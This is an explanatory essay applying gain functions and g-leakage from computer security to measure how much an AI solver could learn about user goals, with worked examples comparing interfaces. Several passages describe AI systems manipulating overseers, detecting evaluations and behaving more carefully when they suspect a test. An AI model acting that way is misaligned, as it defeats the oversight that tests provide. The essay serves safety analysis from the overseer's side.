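# Gain functions for modeling what an AI solver could do with knowledge of user goals

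## What is a gain function, and what can leak to an AI solver?

A gain function is a table of payoffs for an observer who has some knowledge of a secret. The rows are the actions the observer could take, the columns are the values the secret could have, and each entry is the observer's benefit from taking that action when the secret has that value. Gain functions belong to quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system reveals about the data it handles. Mário Alvim, Kostas Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Geoffrey Smith introduced them in 2012, in *Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions*. The theory that grew from their paper is called g-leakage, after the g of the gain function.

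The usual secrets in this field are passwords, ballots and health records, but the mathematics does not depend on the kind of secret. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes how the same framework applies both to flows that people want, such as published census statistics, and to flows they would rather prevent. The framework also fits a solver, meaning an AI system that receives problems and returns answers. In that case, the secret is the purpose behind a request, and the solver is the observer.

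### Why anyone would want an ignorant solver

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for keeping AI systems ignorant of people in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay. A human model, in their sense, is an AI system's learned model of what people value or approve of, or of how they think and behave. Their main example is a very capable AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders are not sure it is safe, so they run it on fake city data and review the results. The designs seem reasonable and come with good supporting arguments, and the builders must decide whether to go ahead.

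Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the AI has a human model. If it has none, a design that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a design that is good, since the AI had no way to aim for looking good. If it has a detailed picture of what planners approve of, its designs will be partly good transit and partly good at winning approval. The builders can't separate the two, because they use human judgement to check the designs. Similarly, a student who studies past exam papers can get the same mark as one who studies the subject, but the mark is weaker evidence that the student understands the subject.

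The essay describes this problem in terms of mutual information, the average amount of information, in bits, that one quantity provides about another. When the system has a human model, its outputs have higher mutual information with the auditors' judgement, so the audit is less independent. Leaving out the human model does not entirely remove the problem, because builders who reject every odd-looking design and adjust the system until one passes are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be much weaker than in a system that optimizes directly against a human model.

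Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns bugs. The first very capable system will probably differ a little from what its designers intended, and a mistake seems more dangerous when the behaviour it distorts depends on knowledge of people. A flipped sign makes a system that solves abstract puzzles bad at puzzles, but it makes a system that encodes human values work against them. Manipulation is the most important case for a solver, because it can use a good psychological model to work out which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They offer these arguments as considerations, not as a proof, and people still dispute whether a solver without human models could be useful enough to be worth building.

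Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) have similar worries in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, but they focus on a different safeguard. Although they list narrowing an AI's knowledge to a single domain as one way to reduce risk, their main proposal, Scientist AI, may model people in any detail as long as it has no goals. Its training rewards explaining the world and never acting on it. Kumar and Garrabrant would remove the knowledge of people instead of the agency. Both approaches need to describe how much harm an AI could do with that knowledge if the other safeguard failed, and a gain function is one way to do so.

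### What a request gives away

Even if a developer trains a solver only on physics and chemistry, people must still send it problems. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that even highly abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them, and that they contain more when someone has tuned the task to a human-centred problem.

In materials science, users specify the properties they want with an application in mind, and those properties often reveal it. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes systems that propose new crystal structures to match a user's specifications. One of them, MatterGen, has small add-on modules that feed the target properties into an already trained model. Other systems take a short text or a measured diffraction pattern as input. Somebody who wants a solid that conducts lithium ions is probably making a battery. A band gap matched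 to sunlight suggests a solar cell, and a very hard, very light ceramic suggests armour.

Nobody seems to have measured how much materials requests reveal, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *IntentMiner*. They studied the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which AI agents call outside tools. The company that runs a tool sees which tool the agent called, with what arguments, and what came back, but never what the user typed. Even so, a company that gets a query about normal blood pressure and then one for low-sodium recipes can guess that the user is managing hypertension. In the experiment, a language model read each call in three passes (the tool's purpose, then the arguments, then the results) and combined its readings into a guess at the user's intent. Three other language models then judged whether the guess matched the original query.

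The guesses matched between 73% and 86% of the time, depending on which model did the guessing. This figure is less alarming for a materials solver, for two reasons. First, the judges compared the guess with the user's query, not with the deeper reason behind it. Second, the arguments were sometimes very explicit. In one example, the agent passes along "high" blood pressure, borderline cholesterol and prediabetes as named parameters. A request that consisted of three physical constants would reveal less. How much less depends on how requests reach the solver, which a designer can choose.

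Any list of secrets to keep from a solver should include the fact that a request is a test, when it is one. An overseer learns little from a test that the system recognizes as one, and current models often can recognize them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had twelve language models read transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation rather than real use. The benchmark scores them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is chance level. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the frontier models were also well above chance. On some sets of evaluations, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview put the probability of a test above 0.83 on average. A model that suspected every transcript could produce that average too, but the AUROC scores rule this out.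 These models read whole transcripts and had learned from a great deal of human writing. A narrow solver given a terse request would presumably do worse, though it would be unwise to assume that it would do no better than chance.

### Secrets, priors and channels

Mutual information could measure the leakage as a single number of bits, but that number doesn't reflect what anyone could do with them. One bit might distinguish batteries from solar cells, or real requests from tests, and an overseer would not be equally concerned about the two. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) states the field's general lesson that no single measure of leakage suits every scenario, so choosing a measure requires specifying the scenario first.

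In a hypothetical example, a materials solver receives a request with one of four equally likely purposes: a battery, a solar cell, body armour, or a test of the solver that its overseers wrote to look like an armour request.

The *secret* $x$ is the purpose, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of four purposes. The *prior* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_x$ that the solver assigns to each purpose before it sees the request. Here

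$$\pi_x = \tfrac{1}{4} \quad \text{for each of the four.}$$

In general, the prior represents whatever the observer already knows about the people who ask, which can be enough to guess a secret. Alvim and colleagues point out that short passwords are weak because people choose them often, and that adding a thousand zeros to the front of one would not necessarily help. Similarly, if nine in ten requests have the same purpose, an observer who guesses that purpose before seeing a request will usually be right.

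A *channel* $C$ is a table with a row for each secret and a column for each thing the observer might see. The entry

$$C_{x,y} = \text{the probability of seeing } y \text{ when the secret is } x,$$

so every row sums to 1. The *interface*, meaning the arrangement by which requests reach the solver, is a channel in this sense. Consider two of them.

Interface A reveals the exact purpose one time in three and otherwise reveals nothing. For example, an office might remove project names from its files but forget to do so a third of the time.

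| Interface A | "battery" | "solar cell" | "armour" | "test" | blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Solar cell | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Body armour | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Interface B always reveals whether the field is energy or armour, and nothing else. The test counts as armour because it was written to look like an armour request.

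| Interface B | "energy" | "armour" |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1 | 0 |
| Solar cell | 1 | 0 |
| Body armour | 0 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | 1 |

The *posterior* gives the solver's probabilities after it has seen $y$. It follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi_x\, C_{x,y}}{p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \sum_{x'} \pi_{x'}\, C_{x',y}.$$

This is how often the purpose is $x$ when the solver sees $y$. Under interface A, any label makes the solver certain of the purpose. A blank leaves each purpose at its starting probability of 1/4, because blanks are equally common whatever the purpose. Under interface B, "energy" leaves battery and solar cell at 1/2 each, and "armour" leaves body armour and the test at 1/2 each. The calculation assumes that the solver knows the table and applies Bayes' rule correctly, which is one of several assumptions that can fail.

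### Actions and gains

So far the model says what the solver believes. What the beliefs are worth depends on what it could do with them.

An *action* $w$, from a set $\mathcal{W}$, is anything the observer may choose to do. It can be a guess at the secret, but Alvim and colleagues think it too restrictive to allow only guesses, since an observer may profit from a part of the secret, a property of it or a value close to it. For a solver, an action could also be a ranking of hypotheses or one particular answer to the request. The *gain function*

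$$g(w, x)$$

is the observer's benefit from action $w$ when the secret is $x$. The simplest one pays 1 for naming the exact secret and 0 for anything else:

$$g_{\mathrm{id}}(w,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w = x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Gains may be negative, which lets the model represent a penalty for acting wrongly. Alvim and colleagues admit only gain functions under which the observer's best expected gain is finite and never below zero. To see why it must be finite, suppose an observer can bet any whole number $w$ on a secret with two values, winning $w$ on the first and losing $w$ on the second. If the two values are equally likely, every bet has an expected gain of zero. If evidence then makes the first value even slightly more likely, the expected gain grows without limit as $w$ increases, and that evidence would count as an infinite leak. Letting the observer do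 nothing, for a gain of zero, is enough to keep the best expected gain from falling below zero.

*Prior g-vulnerability* is the expected gain of an observer who picks its best action before seeing the request:

$$V_g(\pi) = \max_{w} \sum_{x} \pi_x\, g(w,x).$$

*Posterior g-vulnerability* is the expected gain of an observer who sees the request first and then picks its best action, averaged over all the requests it might see:

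$$V_g[\pi \triangleright C] = \sum_{y} p(y) \max_{w} \sum_{x} p(x \mid y)\, g(w,x) = \sum_{y} \max_{w} \sum_{x} \pi_x\, C_{x,y}\, g(w,x).$$

With infinitely many actions, a supremum replaces the maximum. The two formulas differ only in where the maximum appears. Before seeing the request, the observer must choose one action for all cases, but afterwards it can choose an action for each $y$ separately. The posterior value can never be lower than the prior value, because the observer could always ignore the request and choose the same action as before. The two are equal whenever one action is best for every request. Information that would not change the observer's choice therefore adds nothing to the posterior value, however many bits of it there are. Mutual information does count such information, which seems to me a flaw in a measure for judging a solver.

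*Leakage* compares the two vulnerabilities, by subtraction or by division:

$$\mathcal{L}^{+}_g(\pi, C) = V_g[\pi \triangleright C] - V_g(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\times}_g(\pi, C) = \frac{V_g[\pi \triangleright C]}{V_g(\pi)}.$$

Additive leakage is the extra benefit, in the same units as the gains. Multiplicative leakage is the factor by which the benefit grows, often expressed as a base-2 logarithm, in bits. The choice between them matters when the gains are somewhat arbitrary. Doubling every gain doubles the additive leakage but doesn't change the multiplicative leakage, while adding a constant to every gain changes only the multiplicative leakage.

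The choice of scale matters less when comparing interfaces. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) notes that prior vulnerability does not depend on the channel. So if the prior and the gain function are fixed, the interface with the higher posterior vulnerability leaks more on either scale.

All of this needs the channel table, which nobody can write out for requests in ordinary language. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) instead estimates posterior g-vulnerability from samples.

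### Gain without motive

A gain function describes what an observer could do with knowledge if it chose its actions by that table. Despite the word "gain", using one does not assume that the solver chooses this way or has motives of any kind. Similarly, a manufacturer may rate a safe by how long a burglar with a drill would need to open it, and the rating holds whether or not there is a burglar.

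Evidence from language models supports distinguishing what a model knows from how it uses that knowledge. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, and only an earlier clause shows whether the sender wants the work recognized or criticized. Kwon then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers from which a model computes its reply, and tested it on new phrasings. It identified the sender's wish essentially every time in six open models, while a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When the sender didn't state the wish and the model had to infer it from context, accuracy was still 87% to 95%.

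But when the sender wanted recognition, three of the six models left unwanted feedback out of their replies only 57% to 65% of the time. So the information was inside the models, but they often didn't use it by default. Kwon also found that a small intervention could put it to use. Adding a fixed vector to the activations at one late layer of one model raised the rate from 65% to 98%.

These models are small by current standards, and wanting praise is very different from wanting armour. The other three models already acted on the sender's wish most of the time, so the gap between knowledge and behaviour is not universal. Still, the experiment gives us reason not to infer what a solver knows from how it behaves. A solver that has never exploited a user's purpose may already know everything it would need to do so, and a modest change, from further training or a bug, could lead it to use that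 knowledge. We can measure what the knowledge would be worth before that happens.

### One case in full

Take the gain function $g_{\mathrm{id}}$, which pays only for naming the exact purpose. Its g-vulnerability is simply the chance of a correct guess. Before any request arrives, every guess is right with probability 1/4, so

$$V_{g_{\mathrm{id}}}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Under interface A, each of the four labels turns up with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and the solver then guesses correctly for certain. A blank turns up with probability 2/3, and the best guess is right a quarter of the time. Altogether:

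$$V_{g_{\mathrm{id}}}[\pi \triangleright A] = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Under interface B, "energy" and "armour" each turn up half the time, and each leaves two equally likely purposes:

$$V_{g_{\mathrm{id}}}[\pi \triangleright B] = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

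The chance of naming the purpose rises from 1/4 to 1/2 under both interfaces. The additive leakage is therefore 1/4 and the multiplicative leakage is 2, or one bit. Because both interfaces leak the same amount on this measure, it gives a designer no reason to prefer either.

Most designers would still prefer one interface to the other. Interface A gives the solver certainty on a third of requests and nothing on the rest, while interface B gives it the same partial knowledge on every request. Replacing the average over requests with the worst case, a variant that Soares and colleagues also describe, can capture this difference. The worst case is 1 for interface A and 1/2 for interface B. This measure suits an overseer who needs the solver to stay uncertain about every test, because interface A fully reveals one test in three and interface B fully reveals none.

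Averages can also mislead anyone who watches requests one at a time. Soares and colleagues discuss an example from Bielova that applies to the solver once relabelled. Suppose that 7/8 of requests are for batteries, 1/16 are for armour, 1/16 are tests, and none are for solar cells. Before a request, the solver's best guess is "battery", with a 7/8 chance of being right. If it then sees "armour" through interface B, the purpose is equally likely to be armour or a test, so its best guess has a 1/2 chance of being right. Subtracting the first chance from the second gives a leakage of −3/8, as though the solver had lost information, even though it has ruled out the most common purpose.

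The average is still correct, rising from 7/8 to 15/16 once the far more frequent "energy" requests are included. According to Soares and colleagues, the error is scoring the old belief against itself. They separate the belief that guides the observer's action from the baseline that determines whether the action succeeds. Judged by what the solver now knows, the old guess of "battery" had no chance, so the request raised the solver's chance of success from 0 to 1/2. The average is enough for a designer choosing between interfaces before anyone uses them, but a monitor that must decide, request by request, whether the solver has learned too much needs the corrected calculation.

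## What do Shannon and min-entropy leakage assume the solver wants?

Two measures of leakage were widely used before gain functions, and both still are. Shannon leakage is the mutual information between the secret and what the observer sees. Min-entropy leakage is the increase, in bits, in the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* calls the debate over their relative merits long-standing. Writing both measures as g-leakage resolves much of this debate, because it shows that each is right for an observer with one particular aim and can mislead about observers with other aims. Before applying either measure to a solver, it therefore helps to check that it assumes the aim we are worried about.

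### One guess at the exact purpose

Min-entropy leakage comes from the gain function $g_{\mathrm{id}}$, which pays only for naming the exact secret. The prior vulnerability is then the probability of the likeliest secret. Min-entropy expresses that probability in bits:

$$H_\infty(\pi) = -\log_2 \max_x \pi_x = -\log_2 V_{g_{\mathrm{id}}}(\pi).$$

Min-entropy leakage is the amount by which this falls when the observer sees the request:

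$$\log_2 \frac{V_{g_{\mathrm{id}}}[\pi \triangleright C]}{V_{g_{\mathrm{id}}}(\pi)}.$$

One bit of min-entropy leakage means that the chance of guessing correctly has doubled, which happens under both interface A and interface B.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) points out two assumptions hidden in this measure: the observer has to guess the exact secret, and it has only one try. The table of $g_{\mathrm{id}}$ shows three more: a wrong guess has no penalty, a nearly correct guess earns no more than any other wrong guess, and every secret is worth the same. A solver with this aim would gain from concluding "body armour" but not from concluding "something military", and it would gain no more from recognizing a test than from recognizing a battery.

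### An accurate set of probabilities

Shannon leakage needs a different kind of action. Instead of naming one purpose, the observer states a probability for every purpose. Let $\omega$ be the whole list and $\omega_x$ the probability it gives to purpose $x$. The gain is the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the truth:

$$g(\omega, x) = \log_2 \omega_x.$$

An observer who assigned probability 1 to the truth gets 0, the best possible score. A probability of 1/2 scores −1, 1/4 scores −2, and 0 scores minus infinity.

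Suppose the observer's real beliefs are $\pi$. Stating the list $\omega$ has an expected gain of $\sum_x \pi_x \log_2 \omega_x$, and the observer wants the $\omega$ that makes this as large as possible. The answer is $\omega = \pi$, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. The proof needs only the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$. Summing over the purposes that $\pi$ allows,

$$\sum_x \pi_x \log_2 \omega_x - \sum_x \pi_x \log_2 \pi_x = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum_x \pi_x \ln \frac{\omega_x}{\pi_x} \le \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum_x \pi_x \left( \frac{\omega_x}{\pi_x} - 1 \right) = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \left( \sum_x \omega_x - 1 \right) \le 0.$$

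(If $\omega$ gives probability 0 to a purpose that $\pi$ allows, its expected gain is minus infinity and it loses anyway.) So no list beats the observer's own beliefs, and the prior vulnerability is

$$V_g(\pi) = \sum_x \pi_x \log_2 \pi_x = -H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy. After seeing a request $y$, the observer does best to state its posterior, for an expected gain of $-H(p(\cdot \mid y))$. Averaging over requests and subtracting the prior value gives

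$$\mathcal{L}^{+}_g(\pi, C) = H(\pi) - \sum_y p(y)\, H(p(\cdot \mid y)),$$

which is the mutual information. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), use this argument to bring Shannon leakage into the gain-function framework.

The derivation explains why mutual information counts every bit. The best action here is to state one's beliefs, so any change in belief changes the action and earns something. Shannon leakage is the right measure for a solver whose whole aim is to hold accurate probabilities about its users, scored in this particular way. (There are other ways to score a list of probabilities, and they lead to other measures.)

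Vulnerabilities in the standard theory are never negative, but $-H(\pi)$ is negative unless the observer is certain of the secret. We can fix this by adding the same constant, the logarithm of the number of secrets, to every gain, which leaves additive leakage unchanged. With four purposes, the constant is 2. An observer who considers all four equally likely then has a vulnerability of 0, and one who is certain has a vulnerability of 2.

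This gain function also needs infinitely many actions and has no limit on its losses, and these two features are harder to remove. With finitely many actions, a graph of vulnerability against belief consists of flat pieces, one for each action that is best somewhere, while the graph of entropy is curved everywhere. Forbidding the observer to state a probability of exactly 0 avoids infinite losses, but the losses can still be arbitrarily large. Alvim and colleagues therefore leave Shannon leakage out of the rest of their 2014 paper, which allows only finitely many actions.

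The unlimited losses also matter in practice. An observer who gave the truth a probability of one in a thousand loses about 10 bits, and one who gave it one in a million loses about 20. Few real decisions depend on the difference between those two probabilities. A solver that would ignore the possibility in either case gains nothing by moving from the lower probability to the higher one, yet its loss falls by about half.

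### Counting yes-or-no questions

More concretely, Alvim and colleagues explain Shannon entropy using an observer who asks yes-or-no questions of the form "is the secret in this set?" and wants to find the secret with as few questions as possible. The best strategy is to split the remaining possibilities each time into two sets whose probabilities are as close to equal as possible.

Suppose that half of all requests are for batteries, a quarter are for solar cells, an eighth are for armour and an eighth are tests. The observer should ask about batteries first, then solar cells, then armour. A battery takes one question, a solar cell two, and armour or a test three, so the average is

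$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 1.75,$$

which is exactly the Shannon entropy. If the observer asks about tests first, then armour, and separates batteries from solar cells last, the average rises to 2.625.

This is the logarithmic gain function with its sign reversed. Every questioning strategy corresponds to the list of probabilities $\omega$ that would make its splits even, and it reaches secret $x$ after $-\log_2 \omega_x$ questions. Choosing the best strategy is therefore the same problem as stating the most accurate probabilities. When the secret's actual probabilities are not all powers of one half, the splits cannot all be even, and the best strategy takes more questions on average than the entropy, but less than one more.

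On this reading, Shannon leakage is the number of questions the request saves. Before seeing the request, the observer needs two questions to identify which of four equally likely purposes is the true one. Interface A reveals the purpose a third of the time, which saves both questions, and otherwise saves none. Interface B always saves one question, because it reveals whether the field is energy or armour.

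| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the purpose afterwards | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Questions still needed, on average | 4/3 | 1 |
| Shannon leakage | 2/3 bit | 1 bit |

Interfaces A and B are equal by min-entropy, but B is worse by Shannon entropy and A is worse by the worst-case measure in the previous section. A designer who picks a measure because it is familiar therefore also picks an interface without meaning to.

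The questioning game is a plausible aim for a solver only if somebody can answer its questions. An assistant in an open conversation can ask what a material is for, so it benefits from needing fewer questions. But a solver that receives a form and returns a crystal structure has nobody to ask and must act on whatever information it has.

### Why Smith rejected Shannon entropy

An attacker who steals a file is in the same position, and the case against Shannon entropy began with that attacker. Geoffrey Smith, who later co-invented gain functions, made the case in a 2009 paper. Aarhus University's course slides, *Quantitative security* (2025), reproduce its central pages. Researchers at the time were converging on mutual information as the measure of what a program leaks, and on the remaining Shannon entropy as the measure of how safe the secret still is. Smith asked whether the remaining entropy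 indicates how likely an attacker is to guess the secret in one try.

Three of Smith's programs show that it does not. Let the secret be a 64-bit number, with every value equally likely.

- The *one-in-eight program* prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints the number 1.
- The *nine-bit program* prints the last nine bits of the secret.
- The *masking program* prints everything except the last three bits.

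| Program | Shannon leakage | Chance of a right guess afterwards | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-eight | 8.17 bits | 1/8 | 61 bits |
| Nine-bit | 9 bits | 1/2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |
| Masking | 61 bits | 1/8 | 61 bits |

The figures are easy to check. None of the programs uses randomness, so the Shannon leakage is just the entropy of the output. The one-in-eight program prints 1 with probability 7/8, and each of 2⁶¹ other outputs has probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Its leakage is

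$$\tfrac{7}{8} \log_2 \tfrac{8}{7} + 2^{61} \times 2^{-64} \times 64 \approx 0.169 + 8 = 8.169 \text{ bits}.$$

When a program uses no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, the chance of guessing the secret correctly after seeing the output is the number of possible outputs divided by the number of secrets. The min-entropy leakage is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The masking program has 2⁶¹ possible outputs and the one-in-eight program has 2⁶¹ + 1, so the first leaks 61 bits and the second leaks very slightly more.

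Smith was troubled by the comparison between the one-in-eight program and the nine-bit program. The nine-bit program is slightly worse by Shannon leakage. But an attacker who has seen its output still has only one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the secret, while an attacker who watches the one-in-eight program learns the secret an eighth of the time. The remaining entropy doesn't show this difference because it is an average. After the one-in-eight program runs, the attacker needs about 63.8 more questions seven times out of eight and none the rest of the time, which averages to a safe-sounding 55.8.

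Fano's inequality, a classic result of information theory, uses the remaining entropy to give a minimum for the chance that a single guess fails, but this guarantee is often very weak. Smith applied it to a program that prints the last five bits of a 32-bit secret. It gives a minimum of 81%, while the actual chance of failure is about 99.999999%. The inequality can't be improved much in general, because its minimum for the one-in-eight program is 86%, already close to the actual 87.5%. The average number of guesses is no better as a guarantee, since it can be extremely large even when the first guess has a good chance of success.

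A defender of Shannon entropy could also drop the assumption that all secrets are equally likely. The *capacity* of a channel is its largest Shannon leakage under any prior. Smith noticed that, for programs without randomness, capacity equals the min-entropy leakage under equally likely secrets. Measured by capacity, the one-in-eight program also leaks 61 bits, so the two measures no longer disagree.

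Shannon and min-entropy leakage differ again when the channel is noisy. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) compares two channels, each with three secrets and three labels. In both, the observer sees the right label two times in three. The first channel divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, while the second, when it errs, always shows the same wrong label for a given secret. If the secrets are equally likely, both channels double the chance of a right guess from 1/3 to 2/3, so their min-entropy leakage is the same. But the Shannon capacity is 1/3 of a bit for the first channel and 2/3 of a bit for the second.

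The additional third of a bit helps an observer who has two guesses. With predictable errors, every label rules out one of the three secrets, so this observer would always succeed, compared with five times in six under scattered errors. The extra information doesn't help an observer who has only one guess.

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a right guess directly, which gives min-entropy leakage. This measure has been very influential and was still the consensus definition in 2025, according to slides from Aarhus University.

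### Why one guess was too narrow

Smith had doubts about min-entropy leakage from the start because it gives the one-in-eight program and the masking program the same 61 bits, although they threaten the secret in different ways. The masking program never reveals the secret but always narrows it to eight values. The one-in-eight program reveals either the secret or almost nothing, and the attacker knows which has happened.

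If the attacker has eight guesses, the masking program reveals the secret every time, and the one-in-eight program reveals it only about an eighth of the time. Suppose instead that a wrong guess sets off an alarm, which loses the attacker as much as a right guess gains, and that the attacker may choose not to guess. After the one-in-eight program, the attacker guesses only when certain and has an expected gain of 1/8. After the masking program, any guess would be wrong seven times in eight, so the attacker doesn't guess and gains nothing. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare the same two programs under two other gain functions, and find that the masking program leaks more when the attacker has three guesses and the one-in-eight program leaks more when wrong guesses are penalized. Interfaces A and B differ in much the same way, and a solver that risks exposure by acting on a wrong guess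 would gain more from interface A.

Smith argued that an attacker's chance of success in one guess is a basic concern that could serve as a general foundation for measuring leakage. With $m$ guesses, the chance of success is at most $m$ times the chance with one. So if an attacker has a significant chance of success within a practical number of guesses, the chance with one guess can't be negligible. This is a good argument for repeated guesses at the same target, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has a different target.

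The standard example is a database holding the passwords of 1,000 users. Each password is 10 random bits, so the database is 10,000 bits. A faulty program picks one user at random and prints that user's name and password. How much it leaks depends on what the attacker wants.

| The attacker's aim | Chance before | Chance after | Min-entropy leakage or g-leakage | Additive leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
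| Guess the whole database | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 10 bits out of 10,000 | less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ |
| Guess one particular user's password | 1/1024 | about 1/506 | 1.016 bits out of 10 | about 0.001 |
| Guess any user's password | 1/1024 | 1 | 10 bits out of 10 | about 0.999 |

The program gives the attacker one working password, which is everything an attacker needs if the aim is only to get into the system. Yet min-entropy leakage and Shannon leakage over the whole secret are both only 10 bits out of 10,000, which makes the fault look minor. Expressing this attacker's aim requires a gain function whose actions are pairs of a user and a password, and which equals 1 whenever the password is right for that user.

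A solver that handles requests from a thousand teams would raise the same issue. If it could do damage by understanding any one team well, an interface that exposes one team at random has failed, even though the solver knows almost nothing about the other 999.

Rare secrets cause a different problem. Alvim and colleagues (2014) analyse a cancer test for a population in which 1 person in 125 has the disease. The test is positive for 90% of the people with cancer and 7% of those without. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. The best single guess is still "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, even though a doctor would find the result useful. If we make a correct guess of "cancer" 124 times as valuable as a correct guess of "no cancer", because cancer is 124 times less common, the leakage becomes 0.87 bits. The Shannon leakage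 is only about 0.02 bits.

If overseers rarely test a solver, a clue that raises its suspicion of being tested from under 1% to 9% may be enough to make it behave more carefully, even though the min-entropy leakage would be zero.

### Near misses

The 2012 paper that introduced gain functions gives two examples in which min-entropy leakage is a poor stand-in for other measures. Both use a distance-based gain function, which assigns a higher gain the closer a guess is to the truth. In the first, the leakage under that gain function is about 70 times smaller than the min-entropy leakage. In the second, it is positive even though the min-entropy leakage is zero.

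A hypothetical solver can reproduce both effects. Let the gain be $g(w,x) = 1 - d(w,x)$, where $d$ is a distance between purposes, from 0 to 1. If a phone battery and a laptop battery are 0.02 apart, mistaking one for the other still has a gain of 0.98.

First suppose that these are the only two purposes, that they are equally likely, and that the interface reveals which one it is. The chance of naming the exact purpose doubles from 1/2 to 1, so the min-entropy leakage is one bit. But the solver was already doing almost perfectly by the distance-based measure. Either guess had an expected gain of (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99, and the request raises this to 1. The leakage is

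$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.0145 \text{ bits},$$

about 69 times smaller. If the solver would treat both kinds of battery alike, an overseer who worried about the full bit would be worrying about nothing.

The opposite effect occurs in an example with a third purpose, body armour, at a distance of 1 from both batteries. Armour accounts for 60% of requests and each kind of battery for 20%. Half of the armour requests arrive with the label "armour", and all other requests arrive blank.

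A solver that must name the exact purpose should say "armour" before it sees anything. It should say the same after a blank, since armour still has a probability of 3/7 against 2/7 for each battery. Its guess never changes and the min-entropy leakage is zero. The distance-based gain function gives a different result. After a blank, the two batteries together are more likely than armour, and guessing either one pays almost as well as being right about both. The best expected gain rises from

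$$V_g(\pi) = 0.6 \quad \text{to} \quad V_g[\pi \triangleright C] = 0.3 + (0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.98) = 0.696,$$

a leakage of $\log_2 1.16 \approx 0.21$ bits. Here min-entropy errs in the dangerous direction, because it reports that the interface is perfectly safe when the solver can now do something better than before.

We can make the 70-fold gap as large as we like by moving the two batteries closer together, so it is not a typical figure. The two examples show that min-entropy leakage computed for one prior is not a reliable estimate of other risks. Min-entropy leakage is still relevant to other aims, because its largest value over all priors is an upper bound on multiplicative leakage under every non-negative gain function.

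### When to subtract and when to divide

Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage are both measured in bits, but their bits mean different things, which complicates comparing them. Shannon leakage is a difference between two vulnerabilities, and one bit of it saves the solver one question. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of a ratio of vulnerabilities, and one bit of it doubles the solver's chance of success.

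Shannon and min-entropy leakage can differ widely, as they do for a password checker that compares a 64-bit secret with one fixed value and reports whether they match. The chance of guessing the secret doubles from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁶³, so the min-entropy leakage is one bit. The Shannon leakage is less than 10⁻¹⁷ bits, since the answer is almost always "no". Min-entropy leakage is higher for this harmless program because it uses the ratio of the two chances, not because it assumes the solver wants to name the secret. Braun and colleagues also proposed measuring one-guess leakage by subtraction, and under their definition the checker leaks 2⁻⁶⁴.

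The password database shows the same thing. Going from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ and going from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1 are both increases by a factor of 1,024, so the ratio is the same for a hopeless attack that remains hopeless and one that now always works. If we subtract instead, the attacker gains practically nothing in the first case and 0.999 in the second. In the middle row of the table, an attacker after one particular user has doubled the chance of success, but that chance has risen by only one in a thousand.

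Measuring leakage by subtraction can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues note that raising a chance from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more significant than raising it from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is 0.3 in both cases. The first change makes something practically impossible quite likely, and only the ratio reflects that. As a rough rule, they suggest that a leak is significant only when both the difference and the ratio are large.

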